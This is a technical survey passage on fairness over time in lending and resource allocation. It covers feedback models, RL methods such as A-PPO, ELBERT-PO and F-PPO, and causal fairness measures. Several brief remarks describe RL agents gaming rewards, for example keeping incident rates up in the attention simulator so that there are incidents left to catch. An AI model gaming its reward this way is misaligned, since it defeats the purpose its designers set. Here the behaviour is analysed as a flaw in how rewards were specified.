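So far the bank has known each applicant's true chance of repayment, but Liu and colleagues also consider a bank that systematically underestimates this chance for the disadvantaged group. This bank lends too little to the group under both profit maximisation and demographic parity. Under equal opportunity, it also lends too little if its errors make the group's true positive rate look lower than it is. Because its approval rate starts too low, a fairness requirement has more room to help.

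The effect can be large. In the earlier example, demographic parity cut B's gain from 10.5 points to 6.0. If half the people in B with a recorded score of 600 are really as reliable as those at 700, lending to everyone recorded at 600 raises their scores by 18.75 points on average instead of lowering them by 15. B's gain from a 50% approval rate then becomes 16.1 points, which turns relative harm into relative improvement. Errors that overstate reliability would make overlending worse.

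Liu and colleagues suggest that a regulator who could predict score changes well would not need either fairness requirement. The regulator could instead ask the bank to maximize the disadvantaged group's mean score, subject to a limit on lost profit. The bank would then approve people up to the peak of the outcome curve, or as close to it as the profit limit allowed. But the peak's position depends heavily on the predictions. In the worked example, lowering a single repayment chance from 0.7 to 0.6 moves B's peak from 50% approval to 20%.

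### Many rounds of lending

In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues turned this lending problem into a simulation with many steps. In Srinivasan's account for Google, an applicant arrives at each step, and the bank sees the applicant's score and group, then approves or refuses the loan. Whether a borrower repays is random, with a probability that depends on the score, and the score then moves up or down. The same people can apply again later. The bank learns where to set its cut-offs from the results of its past loans.

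The researchers compared two banks. One maximised its immediate profit. The other did the same while keeping true positive rates equal between the groups at each step (equal opportunity), which sometimes meant a lower cut-off for group 2, the lower-scoring group. Under the equal opportunity bank, group 2's average score fell further relative to group 1's, leaving a wider gap than under the profit-maximising bank. But group 2 also received significantly more loans in total. Srinivasan notes that group 2 could count as better off if welfare is measured by loans, or worse off if it is measured by scores.

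A one-step analysis can show the gap starting to widen, but it can't show how many loans a group accumulates or how a fairness measure comes out over the whole period. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the creditworthy applicants in both groups in one year and 90% in both groups the next. Group 1 has 100 such applicants in the first year and 300 in the second, while group 2 has 100 in each. Over the two years, the bank has approved 80% of group 1's creditworthy applicants and 70% of group 2's. The bank met equal opportunity in each year but not overall, because a larger share of group 1's creditworthy applicants applied in the second year, when the approval rate was higher.

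*Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* ran a later version of the simulation for 10,000 steps and found the opposite result for the score gap, measured as the Wasserstein distance between the groups' final score distributions. It also added a version in which repayment depends partly on a hidden trait, conscientiousness.

| Repayment depends on | Bank | Total reward | Final score gap | True positive rate, group 1 / group 2 |
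|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | Profit-maximising | 3,671 | 3.08 | 92% / 32% |
| Score only | Equal opportunity | 3,794 | 2.71 | 83% / 73% |
| Score and hidden trait | Profit-maximising | 1,840 | 2.56 | 86% / 24% |
| Score and hidden trait | Equal opportunity | 1,972 | 2.24 | 74% / 65% |

In both versions, the equal opportunity bank left a smaller gap and earned a higher average reward, though the uncertainty ranges for reward overlap slightly in the score-only version. The profit-maximising bank could earn less because it maximised only immediate profit. The paper doesn't explain why the gap moved the opposite way from the 2020 result. The researchers tuned all the methods they compared, and their runs may also have been much longer, since the score distributions in Srinivasan's account cover only 100 steps. Differences in payoffs or starting scores could matter too, as they do in the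 one-step model.

Whether equal opportunity widens the score gap therefore depends on the details of the simulation. The evidence supports only the claim that equal treatment at each step doesn't guarantee a narrower gap and sometimes widens it. Later papers often make a stronger claim. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a similar environment, with scores from 1 to 10, and describes it as illustrating that methods based on one-step fairness can't achieve long-term fairness.

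### How people respond to acceptance

Zhang and colleagues studied where such a process ends up. In their model, the bank can't see who is qualified. It sees only a feature, such as a score, that tends to be higher among qualified people. A person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on her group, whether she was qualified before and whether the bank accepted her.

Setting the next qualification rate equal to the current one in their update formula gives:

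equilibrium rate = share of the unqualified who become qualified / (share of the unqualified who become qualified + share of the qualified who lose their qualification)

Both shares depend on the bank's cut-offs, which depend on the qualification rates. Under a fairness constraint, each group's cut-off depends on both groups' rates. An equilibrium is a pair of rates that satisfies the equation for both groups. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the cut-offs change continuously with the rates, and that there is only one if decisions have a small enough effect on people's later qualification.

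They then distinguish two ways people might respond. Acceptance may be a "leg-up" that makes both qualified and unqualified people more likely to be qualified in the next round, for instance by giving them access to better resources. Or it may cause a "lack of motivation", so that accepted people make less effort than those who were refused.

The same fairness constraint can narrow or widen the gap in qualification rates, depending on how acceptance affects whether people qualify later. Suppose scores have the same distribution among the qualified members of groups A and B, and likewise among the unqualified, but people in B find it harder to become qualified. B then has a lower qualification rate, so someone in B is less likely to be qualified than someone in A with the same score, and the profit-maximising bank sets a higher cut-off for B. Either demographic parity or equal opportunity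 brings the cut-offs closer together, so the bank accepts more people in B and fewer in A. If acceptance helps people qualify later, B's qualification rate rises and A's falls, which narrows the gap. If acceptance reduces their motivation to qualify, the gap widens.

In an invented example, the bank without a constraint accepts 80% of the qualified and 40% of the unqualified in group A, and 60% and 20% in group B. Under equal opportunity, it accepts 70% of the qualified and 30% of the unqualified in both groups. In the leg-up case, 90% of qualified people stay qualified after acceptance and 80% after refusal. Among unqualified people in group A, 40% become qualified after acceptance and 20% after refusal; in group B, 30% and 10% do. For the lack-of-motivation case, we swap the figures for acceptance and refusal.

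| Effect of acceptance | Policy | Equilibrium rate, A / B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | Profit-maximising | 70% / 50% | 20 |
| Leg-up | Equal opportunity | 67% / 55% | 11 |
| Lack of motivation | Profit-maximising | 64% / 62% | 2 |
| Lack of motivation | Equal opportunity | 67% / 59% | 8 |

For simplicity, the example keeps the acceptance rates fixed. In the full model they shift as the qualification rates change, but Zhang and colleagues prove that the direction of the effect is the same and that B remains the less qualified group in both cases.

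The result changes if the groups respond to decisions in the same way but have different scores. Zhang and colleagues consider a case where the unqualified members of B tend to score lower than the unqualified members of A, and being accepted makes people more likely to be qualified later. If the bank gains enough from a qualified person relative to what it loses from an unqualified one, equal opportunity always narrows the gap. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse it, leaving A as the less qualified group. If the groups would have become equally qualified without any constraint, imposing either one makes them unequal when their score distributions differ.

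Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations starting from the credit score data Liu and colleagues had used. They assumed that being accepted makes borrowers more likely to repay later, and varied the strength of this effect. Demographic parity generally led to more equal repayment rates than equal opportunity did. This is close to the reverse of Liu and colleagues' result, in which demographic parity was the only policy that lowered black borrowers' scores.

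The two papers disagree because they make different assumptions about defaults. In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan to someone who won't repay lowers that person's score. In Zhang and colleagues' leg-up case, accepting an unqualified person makes her more likely to be qualified next time, so overlending does the borrower no harm. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a pattern closer to Liu and colleagues' model, where acceptance helps the qualified and hurts the unqualified, but their main theorems about fairness constraints don't cover it. They warn that small changes in the probabilities can reverse the conclusion. A lender deciding which paper's advice to follow would need to know how a default affects borrowers' later ability to repay, which neither paper measures.

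Qualification rates may never settle at a stable point. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations based on US reoffending data, with no fairness constraint. They tested 125 combinations of probabilities in which a positive decision lowers later qualification rates, and the rates kept oscillating in 29% of them. They saw no oscillation in the leg-up case.

Changing the cut-offs also can't always make groups equal. In the leg-up example, A's qualification rate would settle at 80% if the bank accepted everyone and at 50% if it accepted no one. B's would settle at 75% and 33%. With separate cut-offs, the bank could bring both groups to the same rate anywhere from 50% to 75%. If the two ranges didn't overlap, no pair of cut-offs would make the groups equal, and someone would have to change the probabilities themselves, for example by giving borrowers training or support. Zhang and Hosoi (2024), who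 use mortgage lending as their example, describe conditions under which changing the cut-off is not generally enough to end disparities in financial stability.

The probabilities in this model are fixed, but people might choose how much effort to make by weighing the burden against their chance of acceptance. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2020) analyse that case in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making, when Individuals Invest Rationally*. They find that a separate decision rule for each group works well if the rules identify qualified people perfectly, but otherwise the effects can depend on where the groups start. Subsidising effort leads to better equilibria for the disadvantaged group even when the rules are imperfect.

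### If a refusal also has a cost

In Liu and colleagues' model, a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. They describe the real effect of a refusal as small compared with that of a default. Even so, a group whose good applicants can't get loans falls behind a group whose applicants can.

The paper also shows how to include the effect of a refusal on a person's score. The analysis then uses the difference between each person's expected score change after a loan and after a refusal. If this difference increases with the score, the outcome curve keeps its general shape but moves up or down. Most of the results still hold, provided the profit-maximising policy doesn't lower the group's mean score, but this is no longer guaranteed because every refusal now lowers someone's score.

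The worked example shows how large the cost would have to be. With a repayment chance of 0.6 at a score of 600, B's mean changes as follows:

| Cost of a refusal | Profit-maximising, 20% of B approved | Demographic parity, 50% of B approved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +10.5 | +6.0 |
| 5 points | +6.5 | +3.5 |
| 15 points | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 30 points | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Both main conclusions hold if a refusal lowers an applicant's score slightly, but not if it lowers it moderately. With a drop of 5 points, demographic parity still does relative harm. Above about 13 points, the profit-maximising policy does active harm, which the original assumption had ruled out. Above 15 points, a tenth of the drop from a default, B is better off under demographic parity.

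A refusal may also harm some people more than others. Suppose it leaves a score of 600 unchanged but lowers a score of 500 by 60 points, because people with the lowest scores turn to expensive lenders. Those at 500 would be 22.5 points better off with a loan than without one, while those at 600 would be 15 points worse off. Approving people from the highest score downwards would no longer be best for the group, and the outcome curve would fall and then rise again.

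The widening gap in D'Amour and colleagues' simulation depends on the same assumption, because in that simulation only repayment and default change a score. Their finding about true positive rates over the whole period doesn't, as the two-year example shows. Zhang and colleagues' results don't either, because in their model refusals have their own effects.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) presents a mathematical model in which both granting and denying loans change a group's ability to repay. Lenders that maximise profit separately for each group can then produce a "Matthew effect", where the group that starts ahead gains still more. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate another effect of refusal, in which people stop applying after repeated unjust denials or after seeing what happens to their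 peers.

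## Training with fairness penalties and corrected actions

A lender that equalises approval rates separately in each round ignores how its loans change the applicants in later rounds. Reinforcement learning can account for this effect because it evaluates a policy by its total reward over many rounds. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published three ways of building fairness into one learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They tested these methods only in simulators: a lending simulator like the one D'Amour and colleagues used, and two others in which an agent allocates inspectors or vaccines.

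### Proximal policy optimisation

PPO works with a policy π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s, which usually comes from a neural network. The policy makes a batch of decisions, and PPO then makes the actions that turned out better than usual more likely. The advantage measures how much better than usual an action is:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the total reward the bank can expect from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the expected total if it takes action a now and follows its policy afterwards. If approving an applicant gives an average total of 50.3, and the policy averages 50 from the same state, the loan has an advantage of 0.3. Both totals include later rewards, so a loan that loses money today can still have a positive advantage if it improves the pool of applicants.

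PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average, over the batch, of

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2 and an action has a positive advantage, raising its probability by more than 20% brings no further gain. One unusual batch therefore can't change the policy very far.

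### Penalising the advantage

The simplest way to make PPO fair is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the gap between groups is too large. In *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022) call this R-PPO, and call PPO without a fairness term G-PPO, for greedy. They object that someone has to choose the penalty's weight, and that critics can question the trade-off this choice sets. The agent may also learn to avoid the penalty by collecting small, safe rewards without doing its job. Another option is constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which treats fairness as an explicit constraint. But CPO is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint only after unlimited training, and in one of their experiments PPO trained two to three times faster than CPO.

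Their own method, A-PPO, leaves the reward alone and changes the advantage:

new advantage = β₀ × A + β₁ × min(0, ω − Δ) + β₂ × min(0, Δ − Δ′)

Δ is the gap between the groups before the action, Δ′ is the gap after it, and ω is the largest gap the designer will tolerate. The β₁ term penalizes a gap above this limit. The β₂ term penalizes an increase in the gap, but only when Δ is already above ω. A decrease in the gap earns no bonus.

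Suppose the limit is 0.05, the gap is 0.12 and the policy approves a certain applicant from the disadvantaged group with probability one half. Refusing is slightly more profitable, with an advantage of 0.002 against −0.002 for approving. Refusing would raise the gap to 0.13, and approving would lower it. With β₀ = 1 and β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, the new advantages are:

refuse: 0.002 − 0.5 × 0.07 − 0.5 × 0.01 = −0.038

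approve: −0.002 − 0.5 × 0.07 = −0.037

Approval now has the higher advantage, so the update makes it slightly more likely. Yu and colleagues used these weights for lending, though they rescaled each term first.

In this example, the β₁ term lowers both advantages by 0.035. It never changes the order of the advantages in a given state, because it depends on the state and not on the action. In the ordinary policy gradient, the effect of such a term averages out to zero. PPO's clipping makes the cancellation inexact, but the β₂ term probably still accounts for most of the two terms' effect on the policy, and it covers only one step ahead. A-PPO also still requires the designer to choose weights, since it replaces one fairness weight with two and adds a weight on the ordinary advantage.

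### Totals in place of step-by-step gaps

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*, criticise A-PPO for looking only at the next step. They also criticise methods that measure the gap in each round and add up the results. In their example, a bank refuses everyone in the first round and approves everyone in the second:

| | Blue group approved | Red group approved | Gap |
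|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 100 | 0 |
| Round 2 | 100 of 100 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Both rounds | 100 of 101 | 1 of 101 | 98 points |

The step-by-step gaps add up to zero, although the bank has approved 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones. This is an extreme version of the earlier two-year example, in which a bank met equal opportunity each year but not overall.

Suppose the bank instead gives red's only loan to someone in round 1. Red still has one loan from 101 applications, but the gaps become 1 point in round 1 and 100 points in round 2. A bank that minimises the sum of the gaps would much rather approve the red applicant in round 2. Xu and colleagues call this temporal discrimination, because members of the same group count for more or less depending on how many others apply at the same time.

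They propose summing each group's supply and demand over the whole run before dividing. The resulting supply S and demand D are expected totals, with or without discounting. For demographic parity, supply is the number of approvals and demand is the number of applications. For equal opportunity, both count only people who would repay. The long-term benefit rate is S / D, and the bias b is the difference between the groups' rates. In the example, b is 98 points wherever the bank places red's loan.

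Despite its name, the long-term benefit rate measures how a policy treats groups over the whole run, not the state they reach.

The training objective is

J = total reward − α × b²

where α sets the weight of fairness. Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise sums of rewards, and b is a difference of ratios, so it wasn't clear how to compute its gradient. Xu and colleagues solved this with the quotient rule from calculus. For each group:

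gradient of S/D = (gradient of S) / D − S × (gradient of D) / D²

S and D are each ordinary sums over time, so PPO can treat each one as if it were a reward and estimate an advantage for it. Combining these gives a single fairness-aware advantage, which replaces A in the usual update:

new advantage = A − α × Σ over groups h × ( A_S / D − S × A_D / D² )

A_S and A_D are the advantages for supply and demand. With two groups, h is 2b for the group with the higher rate and −2b for the other. The resulting algorithm is called ELBERT-PO.

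Suppose 60 of 100 creditworthy people in group 1 get loans over the run, and 32 of 80 in group 2. The rates are 0.6 and 0.4, so b is 0.2 and h is −0.4 for group 2. A creditworthy applicant from group 2 arrives, and the policy approves her with probability 0.5. Approving her adds 0.5 to supply compared with the policy's average. If nothing else changes, approval gains α × 0.4 × 0.5 / 80, or 0.0025α, and refusal loses the same amount. With α at 10, the gain or loss is 0.025.

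Unlike A-PPO's penalties, these terms include effects on all later rounds. Suppose the loan also causes one more person in group 2 to become creditworthy later. If the policy approves such people at the current rate of 40%, expected supply rises by 0.4 and demand by 1, so the benefit rate doesn't change. If it approves them at a lower rate, the benefit rate falls and the loan incurs a penalty. So a bank can raise a group's benefit rate by keeping the number of creditworthy members small. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio ignores the size of demand and describe a version with an extra term to control it.

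With more than two groups, b is the highest rate minus the lowest, so it provides no training signal for the groups in between. ELBERT-PO therefore uses a smoothed version that depends on every group's rate. The smoothed bias exceeds the true one by at most 2 × log(number of groups) / β, where β is a temperature setting. With five groups and β at 20, as in the attention experiments, the excess is at most about 0.16.

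### Correcting the decision itself

Hu and colleagues argue that penalties are not enough for short-term fairness, because the law may require equal treatment at every step, including while the policy is still learning. Their method, F-PPO, therefore changes some of the policy's decisions before they take effect. They call this action massaging, after an older technique that changes labels in training data. When the policy picks action a, F-PPO looks for the alternative a′ that minimises the short-term gap, subject to

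| π(a | s) − π(a′ | s) | < τ

When the probabilities of approval and refusal are close, such as 0.55 and 0.45, switching the policy's decision should reduce reward only slightly. PPO then learns from the changed action as if the policy had chosen it. The policy gradient formula assumes that the policy drew its own actions. Hu and colleagues omit the usual correction for changed actions, and they want the policy to learn to produce the fairer actions itself.

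In the lending experiment, τ stays at zero for the first 17 rounds of training and then follows 1 − 0.985ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds since. By round 63, F-PPO can overrule any decision that the policy makes with a probability below about 75%. By round 350, the last one plotted, that threshold has risen to about 99.7%. The restriction to low-confidence decisions therefore protects the bank's profit mainly in the earlier part of training.

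For long-term fairness, F-PPO adds a term to the advantage based on the Wasserstein distance between the groups' score distributions. The term depends on whether the short-term gap is within its limit, 0.05 in the lending experiment:

| | Distance falls | Distance rises |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term gap within the limit | Advantage goes up by the fall | No change |
| Short-term gap over the limit | No change | Advantage goes down by the rise |

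Suppose τ is 0.5 and the policy gives refusing an applicant a probability of 0.55 and approving her 0.45. Refusing would leave the short-term gap at 0.07, and approving would lower it to 0.06. The two probabilities differ by 0.10, which is less than τ, so F-PPO approves the loan. If she defaults and the distance rises from 1.20 to 1.21, the approval's advantage falls by 0.01. If she repays and the distance falls to 1.19, the advantage stays the same, because the short-term gap is still above 0.05.

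The term applies only when short-term and long-term fairness agree, which avoids prioritizing one over the other. It therefore does not penalize a loan that moves the groups apart if the short-term gap is within the limit. Like A-PPO, the term compares only the present step with the next.

### Results in lending

The three papers used similar versions of the lending simulator. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, scores ran from 1 to 7 and the results were averages over 10 trials. A-PPO earned more than a lender that met equal opportunity at each step, even though that lender knew the groups' true score distributions and repayment chances. The equal opportunity lender had the smallest gap. CPO was also among the fairest, but it made no profit.

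R-PPO and A-PPO also earned more than G-PPO, which had no fairness requirement. With perfect training, G-PPO would do at least as well as the other two on its own objective. Its training may therefore have missed the best policy, or the discounted reward it maximised may have differed from the cash total that Yu and colleagues plotted. They observe that profit roughly followed the number of loans, and suggest that the agents that lent more had learned to accept more risk.

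Xu and colleagues report a bias of 0.02 for ELBERT-PO, 87.5% lower than G-PPO's and over 75% lower than R-PPO's and A-PPO's, so G-PPO's bias was about 0.16 and the other two were above 0.08. They describe ELBERT-PO's reward as high and found that a larger α raised the reward in this simulator.

In Hu and colleagues' lending experiment, A-PPO, F-PPO and a lender that met equal opportunity at each step all kept the short-term gap below 0.1, while plain PPO's gap was much larger. All four policies earned similar rewards. F-PPO had the smallest distance between the groups' scores. Under A-PPO, the groups' scores moved apart, as mentioned earlier, and the final distance was larger than even plain PPO's. When Hu and colleagues removed action massaging and kept only the long-term fairness term, the policy was no longer reliably fair in the short term during training.

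ELBERT-PO might also let the groups' scores diverge, since its objective doesn't include scores either, but Xu and colleagues measured only the gap in benefit rates.

### Attention allocation

In the attention simulator, an agent divides a fixed number of units, such as inspectors, among several sites. The number of incidents at each site is random, and its average is called the incident rate. Each unit can catch one incident. A site's incident rate rises if the site gets no units and otherwise falls by a fixed amount per unit.

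Yu and colleagues measured fairness by the largest difference between sites in the share of incidents caught so far. They gave the agent 1 point for each incident it caught and took away 0.25 for each one it missed, so an agent that eliminates incidents altogether scores zero. CPO did poorly with six units and five sites because it drove the incident rates to zero early on. The PPO agents learned to hold the rates in a range where there were still incidents to catch. Utility, as this reward measures it, is therefore a poor guide to what the people at the sites would want.

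With five sites, A-PPO and R-PPO did about equally well. With ten sites and only six units, the agent can't cover every site at once, and A-PPO did better than R-PPO on both reward and fairness. CPO matched A-PPO on fairness. A hand-written rule that sent each unit to the site where an incident was most likely performed terribly, and incident rates climbed out of control. It still beat both R-PPO and G-PPO on the fairness measure, because sites can be equal when the agent is failing at all of them.

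Hu and colleagues defined short-term fairness differently, requiring each site to get the same number of units. They measured long-term fairness by comparing the incident rates themselves. Over 10 runs, A-PPO was the best on short-term fairness but among the worst on long-term fairness and reward. F-PPO had the best long-term fairness, with a relatively low short-term fairness gap and high reward.

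A small example suggests why splitting units equally works badly. Suppose there are six units, and one site has five incidents while another has one. An equal split catches three incidents at the first site and one at the second, whereas sending five units to the first and one to the second catches all six. An equal split also lowers both incident rates by the same amount, so the gap between the sites stays the same. Giving the busier site more units narrows it. In this example, requiring equal units for short-term fairness reduces both utility and long-term fairness.

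Xu and colleagues went back to measuring the share of incidents caught. They found the original simulator too easy because even G-PPO had a bias of only about 0.05. They built a harder one with 30 units and five sites, where the reward depends only on missed incidents, which removes the incentive to let incidents happen. At the worst site, each unit lowers the incident rate by 0.004, but a single step without any units raises it by 0.08. ELBERT-PO had the lowest bias and the highest reward here.

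Some of ELBERT-PO's lead over A-PPO may come from the penalty weights. In this simulator, Yu and colleagues weighted the penalty for a worsening gap about 13 times as heavily as the ordinary advantage, while Xu and colleagues ran A-PPO with that ratio at 0.15. Xu and colleagues' simulator had a different reward, so copying the old weights might not have been right either, but a much weaker penalty would probably leave a larger gap.

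### Epidemic control

In the epidemic simulator, people are points in a social network, and each is susceptible, infected or recovered. At each step the agent can vaccinate one person, which makes a susceptible person immune but has no effect on someone infected or recovered. The reward is the share of people who aren't infected. Each infected contact passes on the disease with probability p, so a susceptible person with n infected contacts catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Yu and colleagues set p to 0.5, so someone with two infected contacts has a 75% chance of catching the disease.

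The groups are two communities that an algorithm finds by removing the links that lie on the largest number of shortest paths until the network splits. The short-term fairness measure is based on each community's ratio of vaccines to new infections. It counts doses whether or not they protected anyone, so an agent could improve its fairness score with wasted doses.

Yu and colleagues simulated 20 steps on a small social network of karate club members and averaged the results over 200 trials. A-PPO and R-PPO were the fairest agents and earned about the same reward, with R-PPO slightly ahead, so changing the advantage had no benefit over changing the reward. Both beat the Max rule, which vaccinates the susceptible person with the most contacts. CPO was also among the fairest but earned the lowest reward.

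Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite for reward. Max had the highest reward and was the least fair, while A-PPO had the lowest reward and the best short-term fairness. F-PPO had the best long-term fairness, measured as the distance between the two communities' health states, and much better short-term fairness than Max or plain PPO. The results may disagree partly because Hu and colleagues' version of Max vaccinates the person with the most *infected* contacts, which is a better way to find people in danger. Whether a fair policy seems to reduce reward depends on how good the unfair alternative is.

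Of the three simulators, this one has the clearest conflict between utility and fairness. Xu and colleagues found that increasing α lowered the reward here, but not in lending or attention allocation. They also tested a harder version in which immunity has a 20% chance of wearing off at each step. In it, ELBERT-PO had a bias of 0.01 and matched G-PPO's reward. R-PPO was equally fair but earned much less, and A-PPO had a relatively large bias. In the original version, all three fairness methods had almost the same low bias, and ELBERT-PO earned the most.

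### Utility lost for each point of fairness

None of these three papers gives enough data to calculate how much utility was lost for a given gain in fairness. Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues present their results only as charts. Xu and colleagues give some bias values in the text but show rewards only in charts. The tables in the papers on A-PPO and ELBERT-PO list training weights, not results.

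Lear and Zhang compared their own method, PPO-C, with A-PPO and F-PPO-L. PPO-C constrains the difference in the groups' total gains in qualification, and F-PPO-L is F-PPO without action massaging. They used three versions of the lending simulator, with repayment chances estimated from two real loan datasets. A-PPO struggled to make a profit in one version. PPO-C was fairly competitive on profit and did best on its own fairness measure. It also left a smaller Wasserstein distance than F-PPO-L, even though F-PPO-L trains on that distance directly. These results also appear only as charts.

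*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) reports a price of fairness, defined as the percentage change in reward compared with plain PPO. It tests a related method, fair-PPO, in a setting where rewards go to the members of the two groups, not to a separate decision-maker. The loss in reward grew as fairness improved, and both groups lost similar amounts. The paper presents this as a shared sacrifice, but if the disadvantaged group is also worse off, the result looks like levelling down.

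The best numbers come from *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, which tests ELBERT-PO and A-PPO (which it calls POCAR). Its three simulators start from real data on credit scores, reoffending and a Brazilian school exam. In lending, a repaid loan earns 0.2 and a default loses 0.8, and the trained policies ran for 10,000 steps. The table below excludes the 1,000 units each agent starts with. The gaps, in percentage points, are differences in true positive rates for lending, in the share of correct decisions for bail, and in qualification rates for the school programme.

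| Simulator | Policy | Gap | Net reward | Reward lost per point closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Plain PPO | 38 | 625 | – |
| Lending | A-PPO | 37 | 627 | None |
| Lending | ELBERT-PO | 30 | 630 | None |
| Lending | A-PPO, all outcomes known | 5 | 157 | 14 |
| Bail | Plain PPO | 9 | −1 | – |
| Bail | A-PPO | 6 | −161 | 53 |
| Bail | ELBERT-PO | 12 | −242 | Gap widened |
| Bail | A-PPO, all outcomes known | 8 | −80 | 78 |
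| School programme | Plain PPO | 15 | 220 | – |
| School programme | A-PPO | 14 | 203 | 17 |
| School programme | ELBERT-PO | 18 | 211 | Gap widened |
| School programme | A-PPO, all outcomes known | 12 | 69 | 50 |

The ordinary versions of A-PPO and ELBERT-PO had outcome data only for people they accepted. In lending, this made their fairness penalties ineffective, because everyone in the data had been approved. Both methods behaved much like plain PPO, so these rows don't show how they would perform with full information.

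When A-PPO had access to every outcome, it cut the lending gap from 38 points to 5 but made 75% less profit than plain PPO. That is a loss of about 2.3% of the profit for each point, far more than the earlier lending experiments suggest. Those experiments used other payoffs and training settings, and the table doesn't show which difference matters most. A-PPO also seems to have lost more profit than necessary, since SELLF, a method introduced in the same paper, reached a gap of 3 points with a profit of 246, without access to the outcomes of people it refused.

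In the school programme, A-PPO with full information earned 69% less net reward than plain PPO and narrowed the gap by only 3 points, a loss of about 23% per point. The policy has limited influence over this gap, which is a difference in the groups' state, because students' chances of passing depend heavily on where they start and on changes outside its control. The 23% figure is also rough, since each gap has an uncertainty of about a point, and the true loss per point could be nearly twice as high. For bail, the changes are too small compared with their uncertainty for the loss per point to mean much.

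## Separating direct from delayed effects of a policy

A gap between two groups' scores after ten years of lending can have several sources. The bank may have treated similar applicants differently, or its early loans may have changed who looks creditworthy later. The gap may also come from schools and wages, which lending rules don't affect. Researchers have used causal graphs to separate these sources and to work out when short-term and long-term fairness conflict. Their evidence comes from mathematical arguments and simulations, some of which start from real credit data.

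### Causal graphs over time

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A graph of repeated lending contains each applicant's group, which stays the same, and her financial status and the bank's decision in each year. An arrow runs from group to first-year status because past discrimination left one group poorer. In each year, arrows also run from group and status to the decision, and from status and the decision to the next year's status.

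Researchers use the graph to work out the effect of an intervention. A hard intervention fixes a variable at one value, for example by setting an applicant's group to A. A soft intervention replaces the rule that produces a variable. Deploying a new lending policy is a soft intervention on the decisions, which still depend on status but through a new rule.

A path-specific effect is the effect of one variable on another along chosen paths only, where a path is a chain of arrows in a causal graph. Suppose an applicant from group B has a 40% chance of approval. If she had the financial status typical of group A but the bank still recorded her as B, her chance would be 70%. If she kept her own status but the bank recorded her as A, it would be 45%. The effect of group membership through financial status is then 30 percentage points, and the direct effect is 5.

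### Three demands on one graph

Hu and Zhang define short-term unfairness as the effect of group on the decision at each step, either directly or through "redlining attributes", which stand in for group and have no legitimate role in the decision. Long-term unfairness is the effect that group has on the last decision through applicants' status and all the earlier decisions. It excludes paths through attributes that a lender may justifiably use and that change only for outside reasons. Utility is how accurately the policy's decisions match repayment.

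By this short-term measure, a bank that sets separate cut-offs to equalise approval rates is unfair, because it treats otherwise identical applicants differently.

Hu and Zhang train a policy to minimise one weighted sum:

total loss = λ₁ × utility loss + λ₂ × long-term loss + λ₃ × short-term loss

Ordinary training isn't enough because the problem is performative, meaning that the population at a later step, such as step 5, depends on the policy being trained. The method therefore trains a first policy on past data, simulates the population that policy would produce, retrains on that population, and repeats until the policy stops changing. The final policy is the best one for the population it creates, though another policy might do better on the population it would create.

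Hu and Zhang prove that the process converges if decisions change people's status only slightly. This condition gets stricter as the number of steps grows, and they acknowledge that it may be hard to meet in practice. They also compute the utility loss on the original data throughout, so the objective does not include any profit from a better pool of applicants.

They tested the method on the synthetic lending data described earlier and on 3,000 people from a Taiwanese credit card dataset. For the credit card data, they simulated the later steps. The table shows results from the last step of each run.

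| Data | Fairness requirement | Accuracy | Short-term gap | Long-term gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | None | 0.917 | 0.174 | 0.340 |
| Synthetic | Demographic parity | 0.725 | 0.232 | 0.481 |
| Synthetic | Equal opportunity | 0.814 | 0.020 | 0.352 |
| Synthetic | Short-term and long-term | 0.692 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Taiwan | None | 0.816 | 0.012 | 0.433 |
| Taiwan | Demographic parity | 0.841 | 0.069 | 0.397 |
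| Taiwan | Equal opportunity | 0.813 | 0.078 | 0.295 |
| Taiwan | Short-term and long-term | 0.687 | 0.006 | 0.003 |

Compared with no fairness requirement, Hu and Zhang's method lost 0.67 points of accuracy for each point it narrowed the long-term gap in the synthetic data, and 0.30 in the Taiwanese data. In the Taiwanese data, equal opportunity narrowed the long-term gap by 14 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but the direct effect of group rose from about 1 point to 8.

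A policy can score zero on both measures by ignoring applicants' status and giving everyone the same chance of approval. Group then has no effect on the final decision, however far apart the groups have moved. The accuracy of Hu and Zhang's policy on the synthetic data fell from 0.80 at the first step to 0.69 at the last, which is consistent with a policy that relies less and less on useful information. They don't report approval rates or final status, so this is only a possibility.

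In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated 100,000 college applicants and required that race have no effect on admission through educational opportunities and test scores. The only policies that met this requirement were lotteries that admitted everyone with the same probability. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a policy with path-specific fairness is almost always worse than some alternative for every decision-maker who values graduation and diversity, however much weight they give diversity. The lottery result applies when the requirement must hold separately for each set of applicants with identical features. Hu and Zhang compare only group averages, which leaves more room for useful policies.

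### When a group-blind policy can't close the gap

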